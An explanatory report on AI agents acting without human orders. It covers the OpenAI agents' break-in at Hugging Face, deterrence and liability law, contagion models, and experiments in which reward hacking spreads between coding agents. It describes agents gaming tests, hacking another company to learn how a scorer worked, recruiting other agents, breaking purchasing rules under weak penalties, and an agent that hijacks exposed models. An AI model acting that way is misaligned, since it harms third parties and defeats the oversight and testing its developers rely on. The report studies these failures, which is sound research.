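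But agents can also share circumstances. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) found that failure rates vary with the scenario in a partly predictable way, both across models and within each one. A crisis that puts many agents in the same unusual situation could therefore make their failures much more correlated than usual, and tests run under ordinary conditions would not reveal this. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that models in coordination games also changed how similar their choices were depending on the incentives.

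*Taxi* (2026) studied agents that check reports of software flaws. It found that two different models working on the same report behaved twice as similarly as one model working on two different reports. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, but one concluded that the flaw was real and the other that it was a false alarm. A second model may therefore catch the first one's mistake even when it follows the same steps, as long as someone looks into the disagreement.

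## Deterrence, attribution and responsibility when no person gave the order

Fear of prison deters some people from crime, which helps protect a shop even when nobody is guarding it. The same fear can restrain a person who directs AI agents. An agent has no liberty to lose, so if it attacks without orders, the company that runs it may be the only one left to threaten with punishment.

### When crime stops paying

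Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats crime as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and money would bring elsewhere. Let Y be the gain from the offence, p the probability of conviction and f the cost of the punishment to the offender, expressed in money. For someone who cares only about averages, the offence is worth

p(Y − f) + (1 − p)Y = Y − pf

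If the person would gain nothing from the best alternative to the crime, the threat of punishment deters them when the chance of conviction (p) times the punishment (f) is greater than the gain from the crime (Y). Becker's full version uses utility instead of money, to allow for people who dislike or enjoy risk. In the simple version, doubling p deters exactly as much as doubling f. But Becker noted that people with experience of the courts thought the chance of conviction mattered more than the severity of the punishment, and that none of the prominent theories explained why.

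A person who directs agents can expect a larger gain and perhaps a smaller chance of conviction. Suppose a hacker working by hand could make $20,000 and considers a prison term as bad as losing $500,000. If the police convict 20 of the country's 100 hackers, the chance of conviction, p, is 20% and the expected punishment, pf, is $100,000, so the crime is unprofitable. Now suppose agents raise the gain to $200,000 and bring in so many newcomers that the country has 2,000 hackers. With the same 20 convictions, p is 1% and pf is $5,000. To make the crime unprofitable again, the government would need more than 40 times as many convictions or a punishment more than 40 times as harsh. This is still a difference of degree, even if no government could manage such an increase.

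A penalty can hurt the company that runs an agent, because the company has money, a reputation and a known address. But since the company decides how carefully to test its models and does not choose the attack, the penalty can only deter carelessness. Suppose that better isolation costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 2%. The company saves money by buying it if an incident would cost the company more than $125 million on average ($10 million divided by 0.08). If there is only an even chance that anyone will trace the incident to the company, the penalty must exceed $250 million.

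### What an agent has to fear

For an AI agent, the main difficulty is f, the punishment, measured as how much worse off an offender is after conviction than it would have been anyway. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) note that the law lets owners delete or retrain their AI systems at will, and that an owner has good reason to do so when a system's aims differ from the owner's. They are writing about future systems that are roughly as capable as people and can plan strategically. Such a system would expect its owner to shut it down whether or not it broke the law. If conviction also leads to shutdown, f is zero, and so is pf, even when capture is certain. Better detection would not help, so this is a difference in kind for anyone who relies on the threat of punishment.

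The agents that attacked Hugging Face had little reason to fear shutdown, since each would stop anyway when its budget ran out. But the prospect of failing the test kept them from submitting the flags they had obtained by cheating. In Becker's terms, they thought p, the probability of being caught, was high, and f, the punishment, was a failed test. The same threat gave them a reason to break into another company to find out how the scorer worked.

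In experiments, current models differ in how they react to penalties. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave 12 models the job of buying printer toner for a company. The law required a certified supplier, and the cheapest one charged $5,200, while an uncertified supplier charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models obeyed every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, but five models still obeyed every time.

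Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres that began fining parents for picking up their children late. More parents came late, because the fine seemed like a price for permission. Some of the models may have reasoned similarly, since an unlikely fine of $2,400 costs less on average than the $2,400 saved. But Gemini did not weigh costs consistently. When the instructions called the rule optional but described a $7,200 fine as likely, it complied only 18% of the time, although breaking the rule would probably have cost more. The agent's employer, not the agent, would have paid the fine, so the experiment measures how agents weigh their employer's costs and provides little evidence about whether they would avoid a penalty of their own.

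Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested whether the risk of being caught deters AI models from cheating. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a test that contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. In half of the 600 attempts, the instructions warned that a human auditor would review every change to the files. The warning had no statistically significant effect after correction. Two Claude models never cheated, and the other three models cheated in 65 to 86% of attempts.

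In a follow-up with seven models, adding one sentence that gave the specification priority over the tests ended the cheating in all 280 attempts. A clear instruction worked much better than the threat of an audit. But the original instructions were ambiguous because they counted the task as accepted when every test passed, so some of the cheating may have been a guess about what the user wanted. A clear instruction would do less to stop an agent that already knows its method is forbidden. OpenAI, for example, had told its agents to use only the intended flaw in each program.

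In *Law in Silico* (2025), language models played the citizens of several countries, and simulated crime fell steadily as the prompts described harsher consequences. It reached zero when serious consequences were likely. But the models were imitating people, so their answers suggest that they have learned that people fear prison, not that they have anything to fear themselves.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

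Salib and Goldstein propose giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They start with a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. Each player gets more by attacking, whatever the other does (5,000 instead of 3,000, or 1,000 instead of nothing), so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

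A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve this. Humans would lose roughly what AIs gained, so the AIs would expect humans to take the right back when it became inconvenient. Trade is different because both sides gain from it and can repeat it. In a smaller version of the game, a successful surprise attack brings the attacker 10 and ends the game, while each round of honest trade brings each side 4. Three rounds of trade bring each side 12, which is more than the attacker would gain. An AI that owns property can also pay fines or lose its right to trade, and courts can fit the penalty to the offence. The rights would thus make f greater than zero.

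The result depends on how long the trade lasts. If a surprise attack brought 100 instead of 10, trade would have to last more than 25 rounds to outweigh it. Most of the agents in the July attack would not have existed long enough to own anything worth keeping. The proposal suits a long-lived system with lasting aims, or one that cares what later copies of itself will receive.

Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that, even with trade, attacking first is the best choice for a side that expects the other to attack. An AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing would have no reason not to attack, and wealth could help an AI become that powerful. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on AIs improving their own abilities without human oversight.

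A reader replying to *Beyond Control*, a forum essay that also favours contracts with AIs, objects that an AI economy might soon outgrow the human one, and that AIs could then easily ignore people. Salib and Goldstein answer that even an AI that is better than people at everything can gain from trading with them. As long as its computing time is scarce, it does best to spend that time on its most valuable work and pay people to do the rest. They concede that this argument fails if the scarce resource is something people need to survive, such as energy.

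Courts would also need to know which AI to punish, which is hard when one model runs as thousands of copies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity owned by a human but run by AIs. It could hold property and appear in court under its own name. The AIs in charge would have good reason to share control only with AIs that shared their goals, since others might spend the assets on something else. A court could then fine the corporation without deciding where one AI ends and another begins.

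### Finding out who gave the order

Penalizing anyone for an attack depends on tracing it to its source, and victims rarely have enough evidence to do that. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it already suspected an AI agent acting on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, but it did not know whose agent it was.

The trail led to computers unconnected to OpenAI. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* reports that the agents had worked through a system that a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, had left open for anyone on the internet to run code on. An investigator who stopped there might have blamed the customer. The stolen data was a better clue, because the only customer files the agents took were solutions to hacking exercises, which are of little use to an ordinary thief.

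Werner's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* reports that when Hugging Face tried to use AI to analyse the attack logs, several leading models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. The company had to use a less restricted open-weight model.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. The Iowa Attorney General's letter to the company (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI failed to notice the attack for a week. During the four days between the two companies' discoveries, Hugging Face could protect its servers, but it could not find out what the agents were trying to do or ask anyone to switch them off.

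Only OpenAI's records could show that no person had ordered the attack. A victim's logs do not include the agents' initial instructions, so the suspect holds the best evidence of intent. A company could falsely claim that its agents acted alone when an employee had encouraged them, and so could a criminal who had directed the agents.

*How to Count AIs* argues that the law should tie every AI action to a human or company behind it. If Hugging Face had been able to look up the agents' owner, it might have reached OpenAI within hours. But the lookup would not have shown whether the owner gave the order. Criminals would also avoid such a system or run their agents under someone else's name.

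### When the director is gone

An arrest deters other criminals and stops the person arrested from committing more crimes. If police had arrested the operators of the 2025 spying campaign that Anthropic detected, the agents would soon have stopped because they needed the operators' permission to continue. But agents that need no permission can continue after their director goes to prison or loses interest.

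Symantec, a security company, found an agent designed to work this way. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agent could take up to 100,000 actions without a person's approval, including finding targets, stealing passwords and reinfecting systems that their owners had cleaned. At the speeds CrowdStrike observed, entering that many commands would take a person more than a year of full-time work and would take the ARTEX framework less than three days.

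The agent was also designed to hijack AI models that their owners had left exposed on the internet and run on them without paying. This hides the director, avoids the account bans that stop some attackers, and means that an unpaid bill won't shut the agent down. Symantec reported in October 2026 that it had discovered the agent with a decoy that posed as an exposed model and recorded the instructions sent to it. The decoy did not run the attacker's tools, so the finding is evidence of the agent's design, but not of how well it works or how long it lasts.

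Ordinary computer worms have also kept spreading after the police caught their authors. But a worm usually depends on particular flaws and fails once enough people have fixed them, whereas an agent can look for another way in.

OpenAI's agents were easier to stop in one respect, because they ran on computers that OpenAI controlled and the company could shut them all down at once when it knew about the attack. An agent that a criminal has spread across strangers' machines cannot be shut down this way, even though a person started it. How long an attack outlasts its director depends on who controls the computers and how much the agents can do alone, so persistence does not distinguish malicious agents from malicious people.

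### Crimes without a criminal

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Someone who tells agents to break into a company clearly has that intention, even though software carries out the steps. The July attack is harder to fit into the law because, as KQED put it, OpenAI's models were told to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. Unless someone at OpenAI knew about the attack and wanted it to continue, no employee had the required intention. The agents may have had something like that intention, but they cannot be defendants because the law treats AI systems as property with no duties of their own.

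If an AI agent hacks a company and no person gave the order, a prosecutor might have nobody to charge. This gap does not exist when a person directed the agents, so criminal law that works against a malicious director can fail against a malicious agent. Civil law and regulation can fill part of the gap, because they can hold a company responsible for how it built, tested and supervised an AI system.

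Werner, of the security company Trend Micro, argues that "the AI acted on its own" is true but irrelevant. Nobody would accept that excuse from a bank whose fraud-detection software froze every customer's account. In Werner's view, a company that builds an autonomous system, tests it with weaker safeguards and fails to contain it has made three decisions it must answer for. Failing to contain the system is not quite a decision, since OpenAI did not choose to let the agents out, but a company can be negligent without choosing the result. The argument is harder to apply to Symantec's agent, because the owner of a hijacked model is also a victim and the person who launched the agent may be impossible to find.

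### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

US states began asking OpenAI for explanations soon after the attack. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) announced a coalition of 15 states on 3 August, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later. California sued the company on 16 November.

California's case does not depend on showing that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents into other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community, and that the danger outweighs the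 social value of the tests.

*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI has described the agents' behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Both statements can be true, just as a dog's owner may have good reason to expect it to bite someone without ordering it to.

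OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It also pointed to its efforts since July to understand and address the problem. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the state's claims.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, far less than the $10 million cost of safeguards in the earlier example. If it instead counted each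 of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered as a violation by each defendant, the penalty would be about $88 million. Depending on the count, the ordered changes and lost profits could matter much more than the penalty.

OpenAI itself supplied the figure of 80, which is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Punishing companies for what their agents do may discourage them from looking for such incidents, if they learn that disclosure leads to lawsuits. Regulators can reduce this risk by punishing concealment more severely than the incidents themselves, but they first have to discover it.

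The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to address the risks of cyber offences and of AI acting outside human control, whether or not anyone intends the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information.

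Some lawyers think the Act covers only models on the market, which would exclude the research model behind most of the July attack. A Commission official gave a different reading in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, a company's legal duties could begin when it loses control of a model.

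Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company with sales of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, enough to make the safeguards in the example worth buying even if half of all incidents went untraced.

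## How a cascade among agents starts and grows

Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face joined an attack that another agent had started, but courts and regulators look for whoever started it. In a cascade, one agent's act leads others to act, so that the total effect far exceeds that of the first act. A cascade can grow because agents pass a harmful plan to one another, join once enough others have joined, or react to one another's output in a loop. Mathematical models from the study of epidemics, riots and markets suggest that the starter's intent affects the size of a cascade much less than one might expect.

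### Passing a plan from agent to agent

Suppose an agent finds a forbidden shortcut and describes it in a message. Some of the agents that read the message take the shortcut too, and tell others. Let R be the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects. The first agent affects R others on average, those affect R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average size of the whole chain is

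1 + R + R² + R³ + ... = 1/(1 − R)

An R of 0.8 gives an average of 5 agents, and an R of 0.95 gives 20. A small rise in R therefore matters most when R is already close to 1.

Every chain eventually dies out if R is 1 or less. Above 1, some chains still die out early by bad luck, and the rest keep growing until they run short of new agents. To find how many grow large, suppose that the number of agents each one affects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. With an average of 1.2, about 30% of affected agents affect nobody, while others affect two or three. Let s be the chance that a chain grows large. A chain stays small only if none of the agents that the first one affects starts a large chain of its own. On average Rs of them do, so the Poisson chance of none is e^(−Rs), which gives

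s = 1 − e^(−Rs)

When R is 1.2, the solution is about 0.31, so about 31% of chains grow large and 69% die out, even though they all start under the same conditions. In a large population where any agent can reach any other and each takes part only once, the same equation gives the share of agents that a large chain eventually affects. That share is 31% when R is 1.2 and 80% when R is 2.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to AI agents. In the simplest version, R is the number of agents that an affected agent reaches before it is stopped, multiplied by the chance that each one adopts the plan. For example, if an agent messages two others an hour for three hours and each has a 20% chance of adopting the plan, R is 6 × 0.2, or 1.2. If the agent corrects itself or its operator resets it after two hours instead, R falls to 0.8,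 and a chain that might have spread through the population affects five agents on average.

Shared memory raises R because a plan can outlast the agent that wrote it. If an agent saves its shortcut in a file that ten later agents read, resetting the first agent leaves the file in place. The agents need not be on the same team, either. Wu and colleagues examined public software for testing agents and found several ways supposedly separate test runs might reach each other, such as shared accounts, folders and networks. With one widely used tool, they started two separate environments and read a file in the first from inside the second. Switching off the second environment's network access closed the route. The test showed that a path existed, but not that agents would find it. In the July attack, however, agents did find one another, and their message board grew from a single request for help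 to about 1,200 participants.

Trust raises the chance that an agent adopts what it reads. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, planted a false claim in groups of six agents. Each agent had its own source with a stated reliability, and the false claim had a stated reliability of 80%. Only the two agents with the least reliable sources would accept it, so a third of contacts led to adoption. Multiplying that third by the number of contacts per agent gives an R of 0.67 for two contacts, 1.33 for four and 1.67 for five.

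The agents applied the reliability ratings exactly, so the experiment shows how contacts and trust multiply each other's effect, not how gullible agents normally are. Under the same rule, an agent rated 85% reliable would have persuaded four of the six and doubled R. An agent that can make itself look more reliable than it is could therefore spread a plan further without contacting more agents.

Cutting links lowers R but also removes a check on mistakes, because agents use the same links to compare answers. In one of Niu and colleagues' calculations, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time on its own. To be right 90% of the time by majority vote, an agent needs independent answers from at least 16 others. If agents accept a third of the false claims that reach them, R is 0.64 with 16 links each and 1.2 with 30, so a network with 16 links per agent can be both accurate and safe. If they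 accept two-thirds, R is 1.28 with 16 links, and no network of 32 agents can be both.

Adding links also does not raise R if each agent can send only a fixed number of messages, because the agent then spreads the same number of messages over more recipients. In small groups, the chance of a cascade rises gradually as R passes 1. When Niu and colleagues simulated the 32 agents, at least seven agents adopted the false claim in about 5% of runs with an R of 0.64 and 20% of runs with an R of 1.2.

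R can also exceed 1 in a mixture of models even if a plan cannot spread within either model alone. Suppose that each agent running on model A persuades an average of three agents, all on model B, and each agent on model B persuades an average of 0.5 agents, all on model A. The number of affected agents then grows by a factor of 1.5 every two steps, so the chain can grow without limit. A developer that tested only groups of agents running on its own model would not detect this.

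### Joining once enough others have joined

An agent might ignore one message about a shortcut but take the shortcut after seeing ten other agents do so. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, described this kind of imitation using a riot as an example. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. Thresholds differ partly because people differ in how much they fear arrest, which becomes less likely as the riot grows.

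Imagine 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends.

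The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter expected newspapers to describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a troublemaker. It is therefore risky to infer what a group's members are like from what the group did, and this applies to AI agents too. More than 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the July attack took part, but that does not show that as many would have attacked without an example to follow.

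The riot does not depend on such a neat arrangement of thresholds. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot when the standard deviation is just under 12.2, but nearly everyone does when it is just over. Both crowds have the same average threshold, so measuring it would not reveal the difference.

Copies of one AI model may have much more similar thresholds than people do, which would make their cascades closer to all or nothing. A single deviating agent sets off the whole group if every copy has a threshold of 1, but no other agent if every copy has a threshold of 2. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found in experiments with coding agents that one accepted cheat by a teammate was enough to make most agents on several models cheat, though not those on Claude Opus 5.5.

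Extra contacts can have opposite effects in the two models. In 2002 Watts published a version of the threshold model in which people respond to the share of their contacts who have joined, rather than the number. Suppose an agent joins when at least 20% of its contacts have. An agent with five contacts joins after one of them does, while an agent with 20 contacts joins only after four do. According to the review *Percolation on complex networks* (2021), cascades in this model can spread widely through a network only if the number of contacts is neither too low nor too high. With too few contacts, the network splits into separate pieces, and with too many, agents don't join because they see so many others that haven't.

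Whether adding links between agents is dangerous depends on how the agents influence one another. A working password spreads by transmission, since an agent needs to receive it only once. Willingness to break a rule may depend more on what other agents seem to be doing. The July attack probably involved both kinds of influence, since agents shared credentials on the board and watched others use them.

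### Two pricing programs and a stock market

A cascade can also grow without recruiting anyone. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than $1.7 million for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook that sold used from about $35. In an account reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), Eisen traced the prices to two simple programs. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's program then set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own the book and would have had to buy the first seller's copy to fill an order.

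Each rule makes sense alone, but together they multiplied the price every day by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a price doubles about every three days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day someone evidently noticed, and the first seller's price fell to $106.23. The other program then set its price at about $135, 1.27 times as much. Under the same two rules, the price would have taken about 51 days to climb from $135 back to the peak.

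The critical value is 1, as with R. If the cheaper seller had undercut the other by 22% instead of 0.17%, the product would have been about 0.99, and the prices would have drifted slowly down. Neither seller meant to charge $23 million for the book, and neither could have found a fault by testing their own program alone.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved thousands of traders instead of two. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the E-mini, a widely traded contract on the future value of the S&P 500 share index, fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in the next 23. According to the two US agencies that regulate these markets, whose findings the paper quotes, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, with markets already nervous. The company was protecting itself against a fall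 in shares it owned, and it used a program that aimed to make up 9% of each minute's trading, whatever the price.

The rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant many willing buyers. But fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. If a program sells 9% of recent volume, an extra 27,000 contracts traded in a minute cause it to offer about 2,400 more, even if nobody new wants to buy. Falling prices also triggered many ordinary investors' automatic orders to sell if a share dropped below a certain level, and those sales pushed prices down further.

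At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. But some individual shares and funds kept falling for several more minutes, and investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier.

People still disagree about what set off the crash. The regulators blamed the large sale, but many critics, including the exchange, disputed this (Fortune, 2016). The seller, Waddell & Reed, said its trade was about 1% of the day's volume and that the market normally absorbed such trades easily, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. In a later version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders did not change their usual pattern of trading as prices fell. Programs can therefore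 take part in a crash without changing how they trade.

A criminal, the British trader Navinder Singh Sarao, was also active on the day of the crash. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he used a program to place large sell orders and cancel them before anyone could accept them, to trick others into thinking that many people wanted to sell. These orders made up 20 to 29% of all offers to sell the contract that day. Sarao cancelled them about five minutes before the low point and later admitted to contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers. It is uncertain how much difference this made. Chilton, one of the regulators' commissioners, had concluded years earlier in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit.

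### What the starter's intent changes

A lawful sale, ordinary trading programs and a fraud all drove the price down at once during the crash. The five-second pause worked even though no one at the exchange knew who had started the crash or why. The models also have no term for what the starter wanted. R depends on contacts and adoption, the riot depends on the distribution of thresholds, and the book's price depended on two multipliers.

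A malicious person might plant a harmful instruction in a file that a company's agents share. A misaligned agent might write the same instruction to get around a rule, and a well-behaved agent might write it by mistake, believing it was a legitimate repair. Agents that read the file later see the same words in each case. If they respond in the same way, the cascade has the same chance of growing and reaches the same size, whoever wrote the instruction.

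Innocent mistakes can also start chains often, even if each agent rarely makes one. If each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a chain, a million independent decisions across a population of agents will start ten chains on average. The chance that none starts is about e^(−10), or less than 1 in 20,000. A company with enough agents should therefore expect chains to start even if nobody attacks it.

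An attacker still has an advantage, because an accident happens once and in a random place, while an attacker can choose the place and try again. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) explains that in Watts's model, a cascade can spread widely only if its starting point connects to a large cluster of agents that will each switch when a single neighbor does. If only a tenth of starting points connect to such a cluster, about nine in ten accidents will not spread widely, but an attacker who knows the network can start next to the cluster every time.

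Trying again helps just as much. The table compares one accidental start with ten deliberate ones, assuming that the attempts are independent and that agents do not become more wary.

| R | One accidental start | Ten deliberate starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 agents on average | 50 agents on average |
| 0.95 | 20 agents on average | 200 agents on average |
| 1.2 | 31% chance of a large cascade | 98% chance of at least one |
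| 2 | 80% chance of a large cascade | Practically certain |

When R is below 1, ten times the effort brings ten times the damage, as it would with ordinary crimes. When R is above 1, a single attempt can still die out by chance, which happens about two times in three at an R of 1.2, but repeated attempts make it unlikely that all of them will. Starting with an agent that immediately affects ten others has the same effect as starting ten times, because each of the ten starts its own chain.

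In Granovetter's second crowd, the riot stopped because nobody would be the second rioter. If an outsider pays one person to break another window, the rest of the crowd joins in. This may be the cheapest way to cause a cascade, but the outsider has to know where the riot would otherwise stop, which depends on thresholds that are hard to observe from outside.

Sarao tried to manipulate the price tens of thousands of times over five years and, according to the CFTC, succeeded on at least 12 days. Only one of those days brought a flash crash, which suggests that the state of the market mattered more than his effort. But Sarao wanted to profit from small price movements, and someone trying to cause a crash might have waited for a day when traders were nervous and pushed the price harder.

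A misaligned agent can have the same advantages as a malicious person. If a cascade would serve its aims, it can look for well-connected agents, reword a message that failed and post it again. In July, some agents recruited others and pressed them to take part. It is therefore more useful to distinguish deliberate starts from accidental ones, since either a person or an AI agent can start a cascade deliberately. Reducing honest mistakes protects only against accidental starts, whereas keeping R below 1 limits the damage whoever starts the cascade.

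Intent can also matter after the start if the starter stays involved. A director who sees a chain fading can write a more convincing message, which raises the chance of adoption and therefore raises R. The claim that intent stops mattering after the start holds when the starter takes no further part, as is usual with false rumours, but is weaker when the starter continues to direct the chain.

### Agents that reason about one another

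In these models, each agent responds to others in a fixed way. The people in Granovetter's model, for example, react only to how many others are already rioting. Real agents can also consider why others are acting. An agent that sees a hundred others using a stolen password might conclude that the password is safe to use, that someone has set a trap, or that it should tell a human. It might also join when few others have, because it expects more to follow. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argues that agents with private information and competing goals can adapt to one another, and that researchers cannot predict the resulting cascades by studying each agent alone.

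Randomness may also make cascades easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that when individuals behave slightly at random, the outcome depends less on small details such as one missing threshold. Someone whose threshold is 2 may occasionally join after seeing one rioter, so the riot can spread past the gap in Granovetter's crowd. Since AI models' outputs are partly random, a developer should not count on a single reluctant agent to stop a cascade.

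Copies of a model that fail together because of a shared flaw can look like a cascade, but cutting the links between them would not stop the failures. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know the order in which the agents acted and what each had read beforehand.

Finally, R is hard to measure. Wu and colleagues stress that it can't be measured just by testing how one agent hands work to another, because it also depends on how often agents meet in practice and how quickly they recover. Unlike a patient who becomes immune, a reset agent can adopt the same plan again the next time it reads the plan. R can also change suddenly if a company gives its agents a shared folder, so a population that was safe when its owner tested it may not stay safe.

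## What experiments and live deployments show about cascades

Nobody can rerun the July attack on Hugging Face without the first agent's messages to see how many others would still have joined. In a laboratory, though, researchers can give some agents a record of a teammate's cheating, give others a record without it, and compare what they do. Vaid, of Harvard Business School, ran 17 such experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their design and predictions in advance to rule out picking a convenient analysis afterwards.

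### A test that only a cheat could pass

Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests for checking its code. One test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. Agents cheated by writing code that gave the required wrong answer, which researchers call reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

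When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file containing each teammate's code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. The increase came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and instructions without the sentence. The first agents to cheat therefore did so without a malicious person directing them or a bad example to follow.

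In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This does not prove that the agents influenced one another, because all agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems. Teams working on those problems would have more cheats in their files and more new cheats even if no agent copied another. The same doubt applies to the July attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably would not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

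Vaid removed this doubt by writing the file instead of letting teammates fill it. Vaid gave agents with the same model and problems files with different numbers of accepted cheats, so any systematic difference in behaviour had to come from the file.

| Model | No accepted cheats in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

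A single example of cheating had a large effect on all three models. For Luna, the model in the team experiment, the effect was smaller than the jump from 4% to 94% suggests, because many Luna agents cheated here without seeing an example. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test all 84 times.

### Permission, rejection and warnings

Agents might copy an accepted cheat because they conclude that cheating is allowed, or because it shows them a method that works. To separate the two, Vaid kept the code the same but added one line to its label, saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Copying fell from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore matters, but most agents still copied the penalised cheat, so the method probably matters too.

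Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using a probe trained to detect a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), agents that saw the cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file, 59 (34%) cheated. That is far below 94% but may not be low enough to stop a cascade. If four agents read each rejected cheat and 34% of them copy it, each cheat leads to about 1.4 more, so the chain can grow. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the file would work better.

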